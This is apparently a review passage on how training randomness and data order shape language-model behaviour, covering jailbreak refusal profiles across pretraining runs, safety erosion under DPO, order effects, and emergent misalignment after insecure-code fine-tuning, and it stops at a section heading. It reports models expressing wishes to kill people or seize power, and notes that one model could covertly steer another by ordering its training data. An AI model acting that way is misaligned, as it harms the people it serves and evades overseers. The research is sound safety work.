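To measure how much chance in pretraining affects finished models, researchers need several pretraining runs on the same data and then several post-training runs from each. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built such a set of models to study refusal, and describe it in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*.

### The family tree

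Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models with about a billion weights each. It covers 25 data recipes, each consisting of a body of pretraining text and the rules for filtering and mixing it. Each recipe has three pretraining runs with different seeds, for a total of 75 pretrained models. The researchers applied the same post-training to each model twice, with two different seeds, which produced 150 finished models.

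In post-training, the models first learned from about 866,000 example conversations, some of which show refusals of harmful requests. They then learned from pairs of answers through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The pretraining seed set the initial weights and the data order. The post-training seed set only the order of the examples, because post-training used no dropout and added no new weights.

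Two models with the same pretrained parent form a parallel replay of post-training. The whole set is a historical difference experiment, like Travisano and colleagues' work with maltose. The pretrained models correspond to the founding clones, and the post-training runs correspond to the populations.

### Comparing two refusal profiles

The main test used 3,212 harmful requests with adversarial wording, meant to make a refusal less likely. Each model answered each request 20 times, for about 9.6 million answers. A separate language model, WildGuard, judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model's non-refusal rate on a request is the share of its coherent answers to that request that were not refusals, and its refusal profile is the list of its rates on all the requests.

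Chang and colleagues compared profiles with the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' rates on prompt i, and ā and b̄ are their averages over all prompts. The correlation is 1 if the two profiles rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. This invented example compares models B and C each with model A.

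| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The correlation depends on which requests a model refuses, not on how many it refuses. Suppose model B fails to refuse more often than model A but has the same pattern of easier and harder prompts, while model C fails as often as A but on a different mix of prompts. B then correlates more strongly with A than C does.

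Sampling noise lowers the correlation, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. A model samples its answers at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Chang and colleagues cite *The Instability of Safety* (2025) for the finding that this randomness flips a model's decision on about a quarter of prompts. If the true refusal rate is 0.5, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or 0.11.

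To correct for this, the researchers measured how well each model agrees with itself. They split its answers into odd- and even-numbered ones and computed the correlation h between the two half-profiles. Each half contains only ten answers per prompt, so they estimated the reliability of the full profile as ρ = 2h/(1 + h). They then divided the correlation between two models by the reliabilities:

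corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

For 12 models trained on one of the recipes, the uncorrected correlation averaged 0.930 between models with the same pretrained parent and 0.767 between models from different runs. Correcting for reliabilities of about 0.945 raises these averages to 0.984 and 0.81.

A repeat of the post-training provides a good check on the correction. The researchers post-trained the same 12 models again with the same seeds, but divided the work among the GPUs differently, which changed the rounding. The correlation between the new and old models was 0.945 before the correction and 0.9999 after it.

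### The pretraining run and the refusal profile

Averaged over the 25 recipes, the corrected correlations were as follows.

| What the two models share | Pairs | Mean corrected correlation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 75 | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| The data recipe, but not the run | 300 | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

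A new post-training seed hardly changed the refusal profile. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The lowest correlation between any two models with the same parent was 0.966, while the highest between models from different runs on the same data was 0.857.

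The profiles are distinctive enough to identify a model's parent. For each of the 75 pretrained models, the researchers took one finished model and looked for the most similar profile among the 75 models with the other post-training seed. The closest match had the same parent every time, and 98 per cent of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. A similar search for the data recipe succeeded in 24 of 50 cases.

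The correlations also show roughly how much two models differ on a single prompt. Within the 12 closely studied models, refusal rates had a standard deviation of about 0.34 across prompts, after allowing for sampling noise. If two models' profiles have the same average and spread, and their correlation is r, the typical difference between them is √(2(1 − r)) × 0.34. This gives about 6 percentage points for models with the same parent, 21 points for different runs on the same data, and 23 points for different data.

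Complete reversals were rare. On seven of the 3,211 prompts that the researchers could compare, or about 0.2 per cent, one model refused at least 90 per cent of the time while another, from a different run on the same data, refused at most 10 per cent of the time. The runs therefore differed mostly by many moderate shifts.

The small effect of data depends partly on which recipes the collection includes. One recipe kept only the 3 per cent of documents that a filter rated most educational. Models trained on it had an average correlation of 0.794 with one another, but only 0.647 with models from other recipes. Less typical data might therefore matter at least as much as a new run.

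WildGuard's errors could also have inflated the result, because models with the same parent tend to write nearly identical answers and it might make the same mistake on both. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote them. By their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher for models with the same parent than for models from different runs, compared with 0.203 by WildGuard's labels. The estimate from the human labels is imprecise, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294, but it supports a difference.

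### How often models fail to refuse

WildGuard missed many refusals, so its estimate of the average non-refusal rate, 52.8 per cent, was too high. A human audit lowered the estimate to 27.8 per cent. With that correction, the rates for individual models ranged from about 21 to 36 per cent.

Chang and colleagues divided the variance in these overall rates among the three things that differed between models. The data recipe accounted for 49 per cent, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the post-training seed for 19 per cent. Data therefore appears to matter most for how often a model fails to refuse, although it has little effect on which requests the model refuses.

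The two results are compatible because differences on single prompts can cancel in an average. A new pretraining run raises the non-refusal rate on some prompts and lowers it on others, so shifts of about 21 points on single prompts leave only a small change in the average over 3,212 prompts. Changing the data adds little to the differences on single prompts, but part of that addition is in the same direction on most prompts, so it remains in the average. The invented models show both cases. C has the same average as A but a different profile, and B has the same profile as A but a different average.

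The effect of the post-training seed is more like the difference between A and B. Within a recipe, the pretraining run contributes about 11 times as much variance to the refusal profile as the post-training seed, but less than twice as much to the overall rate.

The overall rates also vary much less than the rates on single prompts. By WildGuard's labels, the standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points between recipes, 2.7 between runs on one recipe and 2.1 between post-training seeds. The percentages of variance are shares of this fairly small total, and they depend on the measurement used.

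| Test | Data recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in adversarial wording | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| The same requests with a second judge | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Plainly worded harmful requests | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Harmless requests | 12% | 72% | 16% |

Only the first row includes the correction from the human audit. Its 95 per cent intervals are wide, from 12 to 70 per cent for the recipe and 16 to 59 per cent for the run. The second judge was about as accurate as WildGuard in the audit, so there is no good reason to ignore its different ranking. The safest reading is that all three sources affect the overall rate, but the study can't establish their order of importance. The finding about refusal profiles is much firmer, because it held with both judges and for all three kinds of request.

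Even comparing overall rates requires more than one pretraining run. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, the result contradicted the recipes' six-model averages 23.4 per cent of the time. An estimate of a recipe's average from one model has a standard error of 3.4 points. Post-training the same parent four times lowers this only to 2.9 points, while using three pretrained models with one post-training run each lowers it to 2.0.

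### Rerunning the same seed

Models pretrained on the same data differ in their initial weights, their data order and the small rounding errors that arise during training. To separate the effects of these, Chang and colleagues pretrained four more models with one recipe. Two repeated an original run with the same initial weights and data order, but on different hardware and software. The other two combined the initial weights of one original run with the data order of another. All four then received the usual post-training with four seeds.

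| What the two models share, besides the data | Mean corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The whole pretraining run | 0.985 |
| Initial weights and data order | 0.844 |
| Initial weights only | 0.822 |
| Data order only | 0.822 |
| Neither, in the comparison with mixed reruns | 0.823 |
| Neither, among the three original runs | 0.814 |

If the seed determined the refusal profile, the same-seed reruns would have reached a correlation of about 0.985. They reached 0.844, only 18 per cent of the way from the value for unrelated runs to the value for a shared run. Their weights ended up 94 per cent as far apart as those of runs with different seeds. The researchers trained the two reruns on the same kind of machine with the same software, yet the correlation between them was 0.851, so the change of equipment explains little of the divergence. Rounding differences alone, of the kind Summers and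 Dinneen studied in image classifiers, were enough to produce a substantially different profile.

The same kind of rounding difference had no detectable effect on the profile during post-training, where the repeated models had a corrected correlation of 0.9999. Pretraining is much longer and starts from random weights, and Kwok and colleagues' experiments suggest that this early phase is especially sensitive.

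The same-seed reruns were still slightly more alike than the original runs with different seeds, by 0.030. This difference may be real, but the same-seed models were not more alike on harmless requests, where they averaged 0.819 and the different-seed models averaged 0.851.

The mixed reruns are weaker evidence than their nearly equal averages suggest. The researchers' intervals, which allow for a different choice of prompts, put the effect of sharing either the initial weights or the data order within about 0.01 of zero. But the comparison included only four pretrained models, and individual pairs ranged from 0.793 to 0.851. Leaving out one pretrained model at a time gave standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05 for the same effects, so sharing either factor could have an effect as large as the 0.030 seen in the same-seed reruns.

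These results suggest that the refusal profile is contingent in both of Beatty's senses. The same initial weights, data and order led to different profiles, so the starting point did not determine the outcome. Models with different pretraining runs also kept different profiles through identical post-training, so the outcome depended on each model's particular past. The general tendency to refuse was more repeatable than the profile. By WildGuard's labels, each of the 12 closely studied models refused between 70 and 78 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests. Similarly, the citrate replays reproduced the trait but not the exact mutation.

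### Cognitive biases after swapped fine-tuning

Other traits also seem to depend more on the pretrained model than on later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational judgement. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. To measure it, the researchers asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning a figure such as 74 per cent. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1.

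The experiment used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset that developers had originally used to fine-tune each one. Each model was fine-tuned on its own dataset in some runs and on the other model's dataset in the rest, with three seeds per combination. If the biases came from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have had similar bias scores.

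Models resembled each other more when they shared a pretrained parent than when they shared an instruction dataset. The average distance between two models' lists of scores was 1.18 if they had the same parent and 1.33 if they did not, a difference of 12 per cent. It was 1.24 if they had the same instruction dataset and 1.28 if they did not, a difference of 4 per cent. The researchers found the same pattern in publicly available fine-tuned versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

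The seed noticeably affected individual biases. Some scores were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that randomness in fine-tuning changes how strongly they appear.

Their experiment can't show which part of pretraining was responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and data, and the researchers had only one pretraining run of each. A second run of OLMo on the same text might have produced different biases, just as DataDecide's repeated runs produced different refusal profiles. The groups were also weakly separated. The researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which may have limited how much fine-tuning could change.

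### Harmfulness after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much this effect depends on the random seed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on each of two general instruction datasets from which other researchers had removed safety-related questions, running each combination with five different seeds. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled, which they call the harmfulness score.

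Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained for four passes through one dataset scored between 0.73 and 0.82, a gap of about 40 requests.

Part of that gap is sampling noise, because the models drew their answers at random. With 440 independent answers, the noise has a standard error of at most about 2 percentage points, so five equally harmful models would typically span less than 5 points. The seed therefore probably contributed to the 9-point gap, although the researchers picked out this case because it was the widest.

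Fraser and colleagues measured only the overall rate, not which requests each model fulfilled. Their result agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that the post-training seed moves the overall rate by a few points. It is also consistent with the correlation of 0.984, because the rate can change while the profile stays almost the same.

### The opposite pattern in BERT

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues had earlier used the same nested design with BERT, pretraining ten models at each of five sizes and fine-tuning each one five times. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model gave different answers on 7 to 9 per cent of the examples. When the pretraining seed also differed, the figure was 10 to 11 per cent. Most of the disagreement was therefore already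 present between models with the same parent.

The researchers also divided the variance in whether a model answers a given example correctly. They corrected for fine-tuning noise with the same kind of subtraction as in the maltose example.

| Models and behaviour | Variance from pretraining | Variance from later training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest BERT, correct answers | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.5 |
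| Largest BERT, correct answers | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.2 |
| Chang and colleagues' models, refusal profile | 0.162 | 0.015 | 11 |

The variances in the last row are on a different scale from the others, so only the ratios are comparable. In BERT, fine-tuning mattered more than pretraining at every size, and most of all in the largest model. For refusal, the pretraining run mattered far more than fine-tuning.

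Several differences between the experiments could explain this reversal:

- BERT's fine-tuning adds a new output layer, whose random initial weights contributed to the variation in Dodge and colleagues' runs. Chang and colleagues' post-training added no new weights.
- Zhong and colleagues tested BERT on examples similar to those in its fine-tuning data. Chang and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped with the post-training data, so the models had to extend what they had learned to less familiar requests, and their pretraining may have influenced how they did so.
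- Each BERT model gave one answer per example, so a tiny change near the boundary between two answers counted as a full disagreement. A refusal profile records a rate for each prompt, and small changes move it only a little.

No experiment has tested these explanations separately. The type of behaviour may matter too. Chang and colleagues note that measures of social bias in BERT models do shift with the pretraining seed, so researchers can't assume that the main source of variation in one trait will be the main source in another.

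### Limits of the refusal study

The largest models in the study had a billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems. The researchers also tested models with 150 million and 300 million weights on one recipe. The difference in correlation between a shared run and a new run was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. These results don't reliably predict whether the pretraining run will matter less in larger models, because the trend reversed when the judge labelled answers as harmful or harmless instead of as refusals or non-refusals. The smaller models also failed to refuse most of the adversarial requests, which left less room for their profiles to differ.

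The study did not go further because of the computing time required. Each pretraining rerun took about 745 GPU-hours, or four days on eight GPUs, while one post-training run took about 30 GPU-hours. Another team's pretraining runs for models with seven billion weights took about 15,000 GPU-hours each on older GPUs.

All the models also came from one family and received one style of post-training. Replacing the safety examples barely changed the main result (0.178 compared with 0.175), but the two training stages stayed the same. Neither stage used reinforcement learning, where the post-training seed might have more influence because it also affects which answers the model learns from.

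The researchers compared only finished pretraining runs, so their results don't show whether the refusal profiles diverged in the first steps or much later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that changing only the final stretch of pretraining data can alter refusal after identical post-training.

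## Changing the order of the training data

The experiments described so far mostly reshuffle the training data and treat its order as a source of random variation. In Chang and colleagues' refusal study, for example, pretraining runs that shared only their data order were no more alike than runs that shared neither data order nor initial weights.

Developers also choose some orders deliberately, for example by putting safety training after helpfulness training. Such an order is an intervention, and researchers want to know whether it makes an outcome more or less likely. In Beatty's terms, reshuffling the data tests for unpredictability, while comparing chosen orders tests for causal dependence.

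Reshuffled runs can't show what a deliberate order would do, because random shuffles nearly always spread each kind of text across the whole run. Suppose 10 of 1,000 documents are about safety. The chance that a shuffle puts all ten in the last tenth of the run is less than one in 10 billion. A hundred reshuffled runs could therefore behave the same way even if saving the safety documents for the end would change the result.

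### Different endings to one pretraining run

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro varied the last text a model sees in pretraining. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, after 49 billion tokens of training. From it they trained six branches for another 500 million tokens each, about 1 per cent of the earlier amount. Each branch received a different kind of text:

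- ordinary web text, which served as the comparison
- web text selected by a different filter
- safety text, consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts
- text about values and how AI models should behave
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

All six branches then went through the same two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning they learned from 100,000 examples, some of which show refusals. DPO, which Chang and colleagues also used, then trained them on 60,000 pairs of answers, chosen for general helpfulness. This second stage did not reward refusal, and it weakened the refusals the models had just learned. The researchers call that loss erosion:

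erosion = refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning − refusal rate after DPO

This is a historical difference experiment because models with different training histories receive the same further training. The table gives average results on three sets of harmful requests, excluding prompts that overlapped with the safety text. The last row shows the original checkpoint, which went straight to post-training.

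| Final pretraining text | Refusal after fine-tuning | Refusal after DPO | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 89.5% | 57.3% | 32.2 points |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 64.2% | 24.0 points |
| None added | 87.6% | 49.8% | 37.8 points |

After fine-tuning, the web and safety branches were within about a point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions. A developer who tested them at that stage would have treated them as equivalent. Later shared training revealed a difference that those tests had missed, whereas in Travisano and colleagues' maltose experiment, visible differences between the clones shrank under shared conditions.

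DPO changed the weights of both branches by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety branch did not keep its refusals by resisting training in general. Copying refusal phrases is also an unlikely explanation, because the text about values contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. The mathematical pages and the differently filtered web text gave no consistent protection either. The educational text is harder to explain, because it had nothing to do with safety, yet after DPO that branch's overall refusal rate was not clearly different from the safety branch's.

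Reinforcement learning produced the same kind of difference. When the researchers rewarded both branches for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both reached about 59 per cent accuracy. The web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points during this training, and the safety branch's fell by 6.1. With a second arithmetic task, the rates fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

The safety branch also more often refused harmless requests that only sounded risky. The finding is limited to refusal, because the ranking of the branches on flattery changed with the scoring method and the other traits the researchers tested showed no consistent pattern.

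### The same text in opposite orders

The six branches were trained on different text, so comparing them can't separate the effect of order from the effect of content. To isolate order, the researchers trained two more branches on 500 million tokens of the safety text and 500 million tokens of the differently filtered web text. One branch received the safety text last and the other received it first.

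| Set of harmful requests | Erosion with safety text last | Erosion with safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 points | 12.7 points |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 points | 44.2 points |
| XSTest | 34.8 points | 50.7 points |
| Average | 20.9 points | 35.9 points |

Putting the safety text last reduced the erosion of refusal by 15 points on average. When web text came after the safety text, it easily erased this protection, and refusal fell about as much as in models trained only on web text.

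The researchers used three seeds for post-training, but these did not cover the final stretch of pretraining, so part of the difference between branches could be luck in that stretch. Two further experiments make luck an unlikely explanation for the whole effect. In one, they retrained the safety branch with a single pass through its text instead of 2.3, and most of the protection remained. In the other, they repeated the comparison with a different model, Pythia-1B, and the safety text reduced erosion from 25.3 to 10.5 points.

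The effect was much weaker in models that had already trained for longer. The next table shows how much the safety text reduced erosion compared with web text. These figures include the overlapping prompts, so the first is slightly higher than the 8.2 points implied by the earlier table.

| Earlier training | Final stretch | Share of earlier training | Reduction in erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 500 million tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
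| 504 billion tokens | 500 million tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 500 million tokens | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

Shortening the final stretch at the early checkpoint had a similar effect. Fifty million tokens, or 0.1 per cent of the earlier training, still gave a clear reduction, but 5 million gave almost none. The researchers conclude that the reduction depends on the length of the final stretch relative to all the training before it.

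The evidence for that rule is incomplete. The result at 504 billion tokens had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the effect may be zero, even though the same share had a clear effect at the early checkpoint. At 4 trillion tokens, both branches still refused nearly every AdvBench request after DPO, so that test could hardly have shown a difference. The researchers did not try a 1 per cent intervention at that checkpoint, which would require 40 billion tokens.

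### Information present only in the order

The OLMo experiment rearranged large blocks of text. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) rearranged individual examples and found that a network can learn something that none of the examples contains.

LeDoux trained a small network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 9,973, so that 9,000 + 2,000 gives 1,027. The training data contained 300,000 of the roughly 99 million possible sums. Four versions of the network had the same starting weights, sums and settings, and differed only in the order of the sums.

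| Order of the sums | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|
| Sorted so that the first number rises in steps of 99 | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| One random shuffle, repeated in every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| A new random shuffle in every pass | 0.3% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% after 5,000 passes, no better than guessing |

Networks can solve this kind of sum by representing the numbers with a set of waves. In the network trained on steps of 99, the strongest wave completed 101 cycles over the full range of numbers. It therefore repeated every 9,973 ÷ 101 = 98.7 numbers, which is almost exactly the step used in the sorting. That step can be found only by comparing one sum with the next.

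The wave was already the strongest by the third pass. It appeared with all six seeds LeDoux tried, although each seed set different initial weights and a different sample of sums. The network trained on one repeated shuffle first settled on a wave with 2,205 cycles instead. These results are strong evidence that the order shaped what the networks learned.

The evidence on accuracy is less complete. Five of the six seeds learned the task within 700 passes with the sorted order, and all six did with a repeated shuffle. LeDoux ran the other two orders with only one seed each. The gap between 0.3 and 99.5 per cent is very large, but one run isn't enough to establish how often a network with fresh shuffles would succeed.

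The influence of order follows from the way training updates weights. After a step on batch A, the gradient for batch B is approximately

∇L_B(w − η∇L_A(w)) ≈ ∇L_B(w) − ηH_B∇L_A(w)

Here w stands for the weights before the step on A, η is the learning rate, and H_B describes how the gradient for B changes with the weights. The last term depends on which batch came before B.

A made-up example with one weight shows the effect. The weight starts at 0. A step on batch A moves it halfway from its current value to 10, and a step on batch B moves it halfway to 0. The weight goes to 5 and then 2.5 if A comes first, but stays at 0 and then goes to 5 if B comes first.

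If the data is reshuffled before each pass, example A comes before example B about as often as after it, so the effects of their order mostly cancel over many passes. If every pass repeats the same order, these effects can accumulate. Ten thousand equal pushes in one direction add up to 10,000 times the size of one push, but in random directions they typically add up to only about 100 times, the square root of their number.

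Order mattered much less when the network had enough examples. In a smaller version of the task, LeDoux used remainders after dividing by 97 and trained on about a quarter of all possible sums. Networks with fresh shuffles also learned this version, and the two fixed orders reduced the number of passes needed by only 9 to 32 per cent.

The large effect also depends on the task, because almost any repeated order of the numbers contains waves that help with this kind of addition. LeDoux notes that other tasks may offer no such advantage. Language models often see most of their pretraining text only once, so a signal can't build up over many passes through that text in the same order.

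LeDoux warns that a model choosing another model's training data could influence that model just by ordering the data, and inspecting individual examples would not reveal this. The experiment makes the concern reasonable, but it did not test language models or dispositions.

### Reversed tasks followed by common training

Two models that learned the same things in different orders might become alike if they were then given enough of the same training. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested this with small networks that recognize handwritten digits.

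The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same batches of all ten digits in the same order. Without this common phase, the networks would differ because each had partly forgotten the group it learned first.

Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy and were within 0.2 points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 training steps.

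To compare the networks internally, Mutlu used centred kernel alignment (CKA). This measures how similarly two networks' internal activity varies across the same images, and it is 1 when the patterns match. The difference score averages the measure over two layers:

difference = 1 − (CKA of layer 1 + CKA of layer 2) ÷ 2

For example, if the two layers had values of 0.90 and 0.82, the score would be 0.14. The 16 pairs, which were matched in overall accuracy, had an average score of 0.139, and their networks gave different answers on 3.1 per cent of the test images.

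Further shared training did not remove the internal difference. In a separate run with five pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 after 50,000. Five pairs are too few to show that the difference was growing, but it was clearly not fading. It also appeared when both tasks used all ten digits and one task rotated the images by 90 degrees, so it did not depend on learning separate groups of digits.

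The internal difference had little practical importance for recognizing digits, because the networks held almost the same information about them, arranged differently. Mutlu froze the networks and trained a simple new classifier on the internal activity of each. The average accuracies for the two training orders differed by only 0.09 points with 500 examples of each digit, and by 0.58 points with 50.

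Mutlu attributes the remaining difference to training history, but the experiment included no pairs of networks that learned the tasks in the same order with different shuffles. Without such pairs, there is no way to tell whether 0.139 is large. The networks trained by Kwok and colleagues and by Summers and Dinneen diverged without any deliberate change of order, so two of Mutlu's networks with the same task order might have differed just as much.

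### Measuring order against retraining

A method for making this comparison comes from research on estimating how much each of several datasets contributes to a model's behaviour. The estimation method in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) trains on one dataset after another, and it works only if the order makes little difference.

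They prove that the order of the datasets has no effect under perfect optimization. Each dataset then adds a fixed amount to the log-probability of an answer, apart from a correction that is the same for every answer to a prompt, and these amounts add up to the same total in any order. Real training never reaches perfect optimization, so they also measure the effect of order directly.

For each test prompt, they had a better and a worse answer. They calculated the model's preference gap, which is the log-probability of the better answer minus that of the worse one. The difference between two models is the average absolute difference between their gaps. They then divided the effect of order by ordinary retraining variation:

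ratio = difference between runs with different orders ÷ average difference between runs with the same order and different seeds

In this invented example, a model trains on datasets A and B.

| Order and seed | Gap on prompt 1 | Gap on prompt 2 | Gap on prompt 3 | Difference from the first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then B, seed 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | |
| A then B, seed 2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
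| B then A, seed 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

The ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.3. Without the second run, the whole difference of 0.4 would look like an effect of data order, even though changing only the seed produces a difference of 0.3.

If order has no effect of its own, the ratio should be about 1 rather than 0, because runs with different orders also differ by ordinary chance. If the effects of order and chance are independent and roughly normal, their squares add. In the example, the part due to order is then √(0.4² − 0.3²), or about 0.26.

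Tamine and colleagues tested four language models with three, six and nine datasets, using three orders for each combination. No ratio exceeded 2, so they conclude that order effects are on the same scale as retraining variation. Order may still have had an effect. By the calculation above, a ratio of 2 would imply an order effect √(2² − 1²), or about 1.7, times as large as the retraining variation. Their datasets came from one collection of general preference data, and order could matter more when the stages teach conflicting behaviours.

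Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, describes training a model with 27 billion weights in two stages. A safety stage taught it not to guess when a question about social groups lacked the necessary information. A compliance stage taught it to include required warnings in investment advice. Han trained one model with each order of the stages.

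| Last stage | Stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions | Required warnings included |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 7.56% | 95.6% |
| Safety | 2.73% | 89.3% |

Each model did better on the behaviour it had learned last, similar to the advantage of putting safety text last in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. The models' rates of stereotyped answers differed by 4.83 points. To judge the size of that gap, Han retrained the safety stage with two more seeds. The highest and lowest of the three results differed by 1.5 to 1.9 points, depending on how Han counted unreadable answers. The gap between the orders was therefore 2.5 to 3.2 times that range. Dividing instead by the average difference between pairs of runs, as Tamine and colleagues do, would give a ratio of about 3.7 to 4.7.

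Han still does not conclude that order caused the gap. Han used the extra seeds to measure variation in only one training sequence, and ran each of the two orders being compared only once. Variation can differ greatly even between similar procedures. Elsewhere in the study, Han trained the model on four kinds of text, with three seeds each, and measured how often it answered ambiguous questions instead of declining. Across seeds, this rate varied by 0.2 to 0.9 points for three kinds of text, but by 4.2 points for the fourth. If results for either order of the safety and compliance stages vary as much, chance could account for most of the 4.83-point gap. Han would need several runs of both orders to find out.

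## Misaligned behaviour across repeated training runs

Many studies of how models become misaligned (act on aims their developers did not want) rely on single runs, as Han's comparison of training orders does. Researchers have repeated runs for two kinds of training: fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples, and reinforcement learning in which a model can earn rewards by cheating.

### The insecure-code experiment

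Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in a 2025 paper of that name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through safety training, to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, so further training on code was not enough to cause the change.

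The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20 per cent of the original model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for their interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and classed 7.5 per cent of answers to the eight questions as misaligned, compared with 0.2 per cent after training on secure code. The drop from 20 to 7.5 per cent could be due to chance variation between runs or differences in how the two teams scored the answers.

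*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates can have very different behavioural profiles. In Chang and colleagues' refusal study, the overall rate and the profile varied for different reasons, so a replay may reproduce one without the other.

### Two runs each of 12 open models

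Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 models with public weights, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained one version of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a second seed for all but one model. Each trained model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. The outcome was the difference between the two versions:

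gap = mean score after secure code − mean score after insecure code

The researchers counted a run as misaligned if the gap was statistically significant. In the table, "Base" marks models that were pretrained but not post-trained.

| Model | Weights | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | 2 of 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 2 of 2 |
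| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1 of 2 |
| Seven other models | 4 to 120 billion | −1.46 to 0.33 | −0.48 to 0.35 | 0 of 13 |

Only two models became misaligned with both seeds. Emergent misalignment might therefore vary with the seed, the starting model or the length of training, but the evidence differs for each of these claims.

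### Variation by seed

Three models became misaligned with one seed but not the other. This is weaker evidence of run-to-run variation than it seems, because two nearly equal results can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. For Llama-3.1-70B, the first seed gave a gap of 0.99 with a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, which implies a standard error of about 0.5. The two seeds' gaps differ by 1.07. If the second gap is equally uncertain, that difference has a standard error of about 0.7, so measurement noise could explain it. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base gives a difference of 0.95 with a standard error of about 1.4. Only the difference for Qwen3-30B-Base is somewhat harder to attribute to noise.

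Two runs per model also give a very imprecise estimate of potentiation. If both runs become misaligned, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true probability of misalignment is 16 to 100 per cent. If only one does, the interval is 1 to 99 per cent. Two runs are also too few to show whether a model's outcomes form two peaks, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

### Variation by starting model

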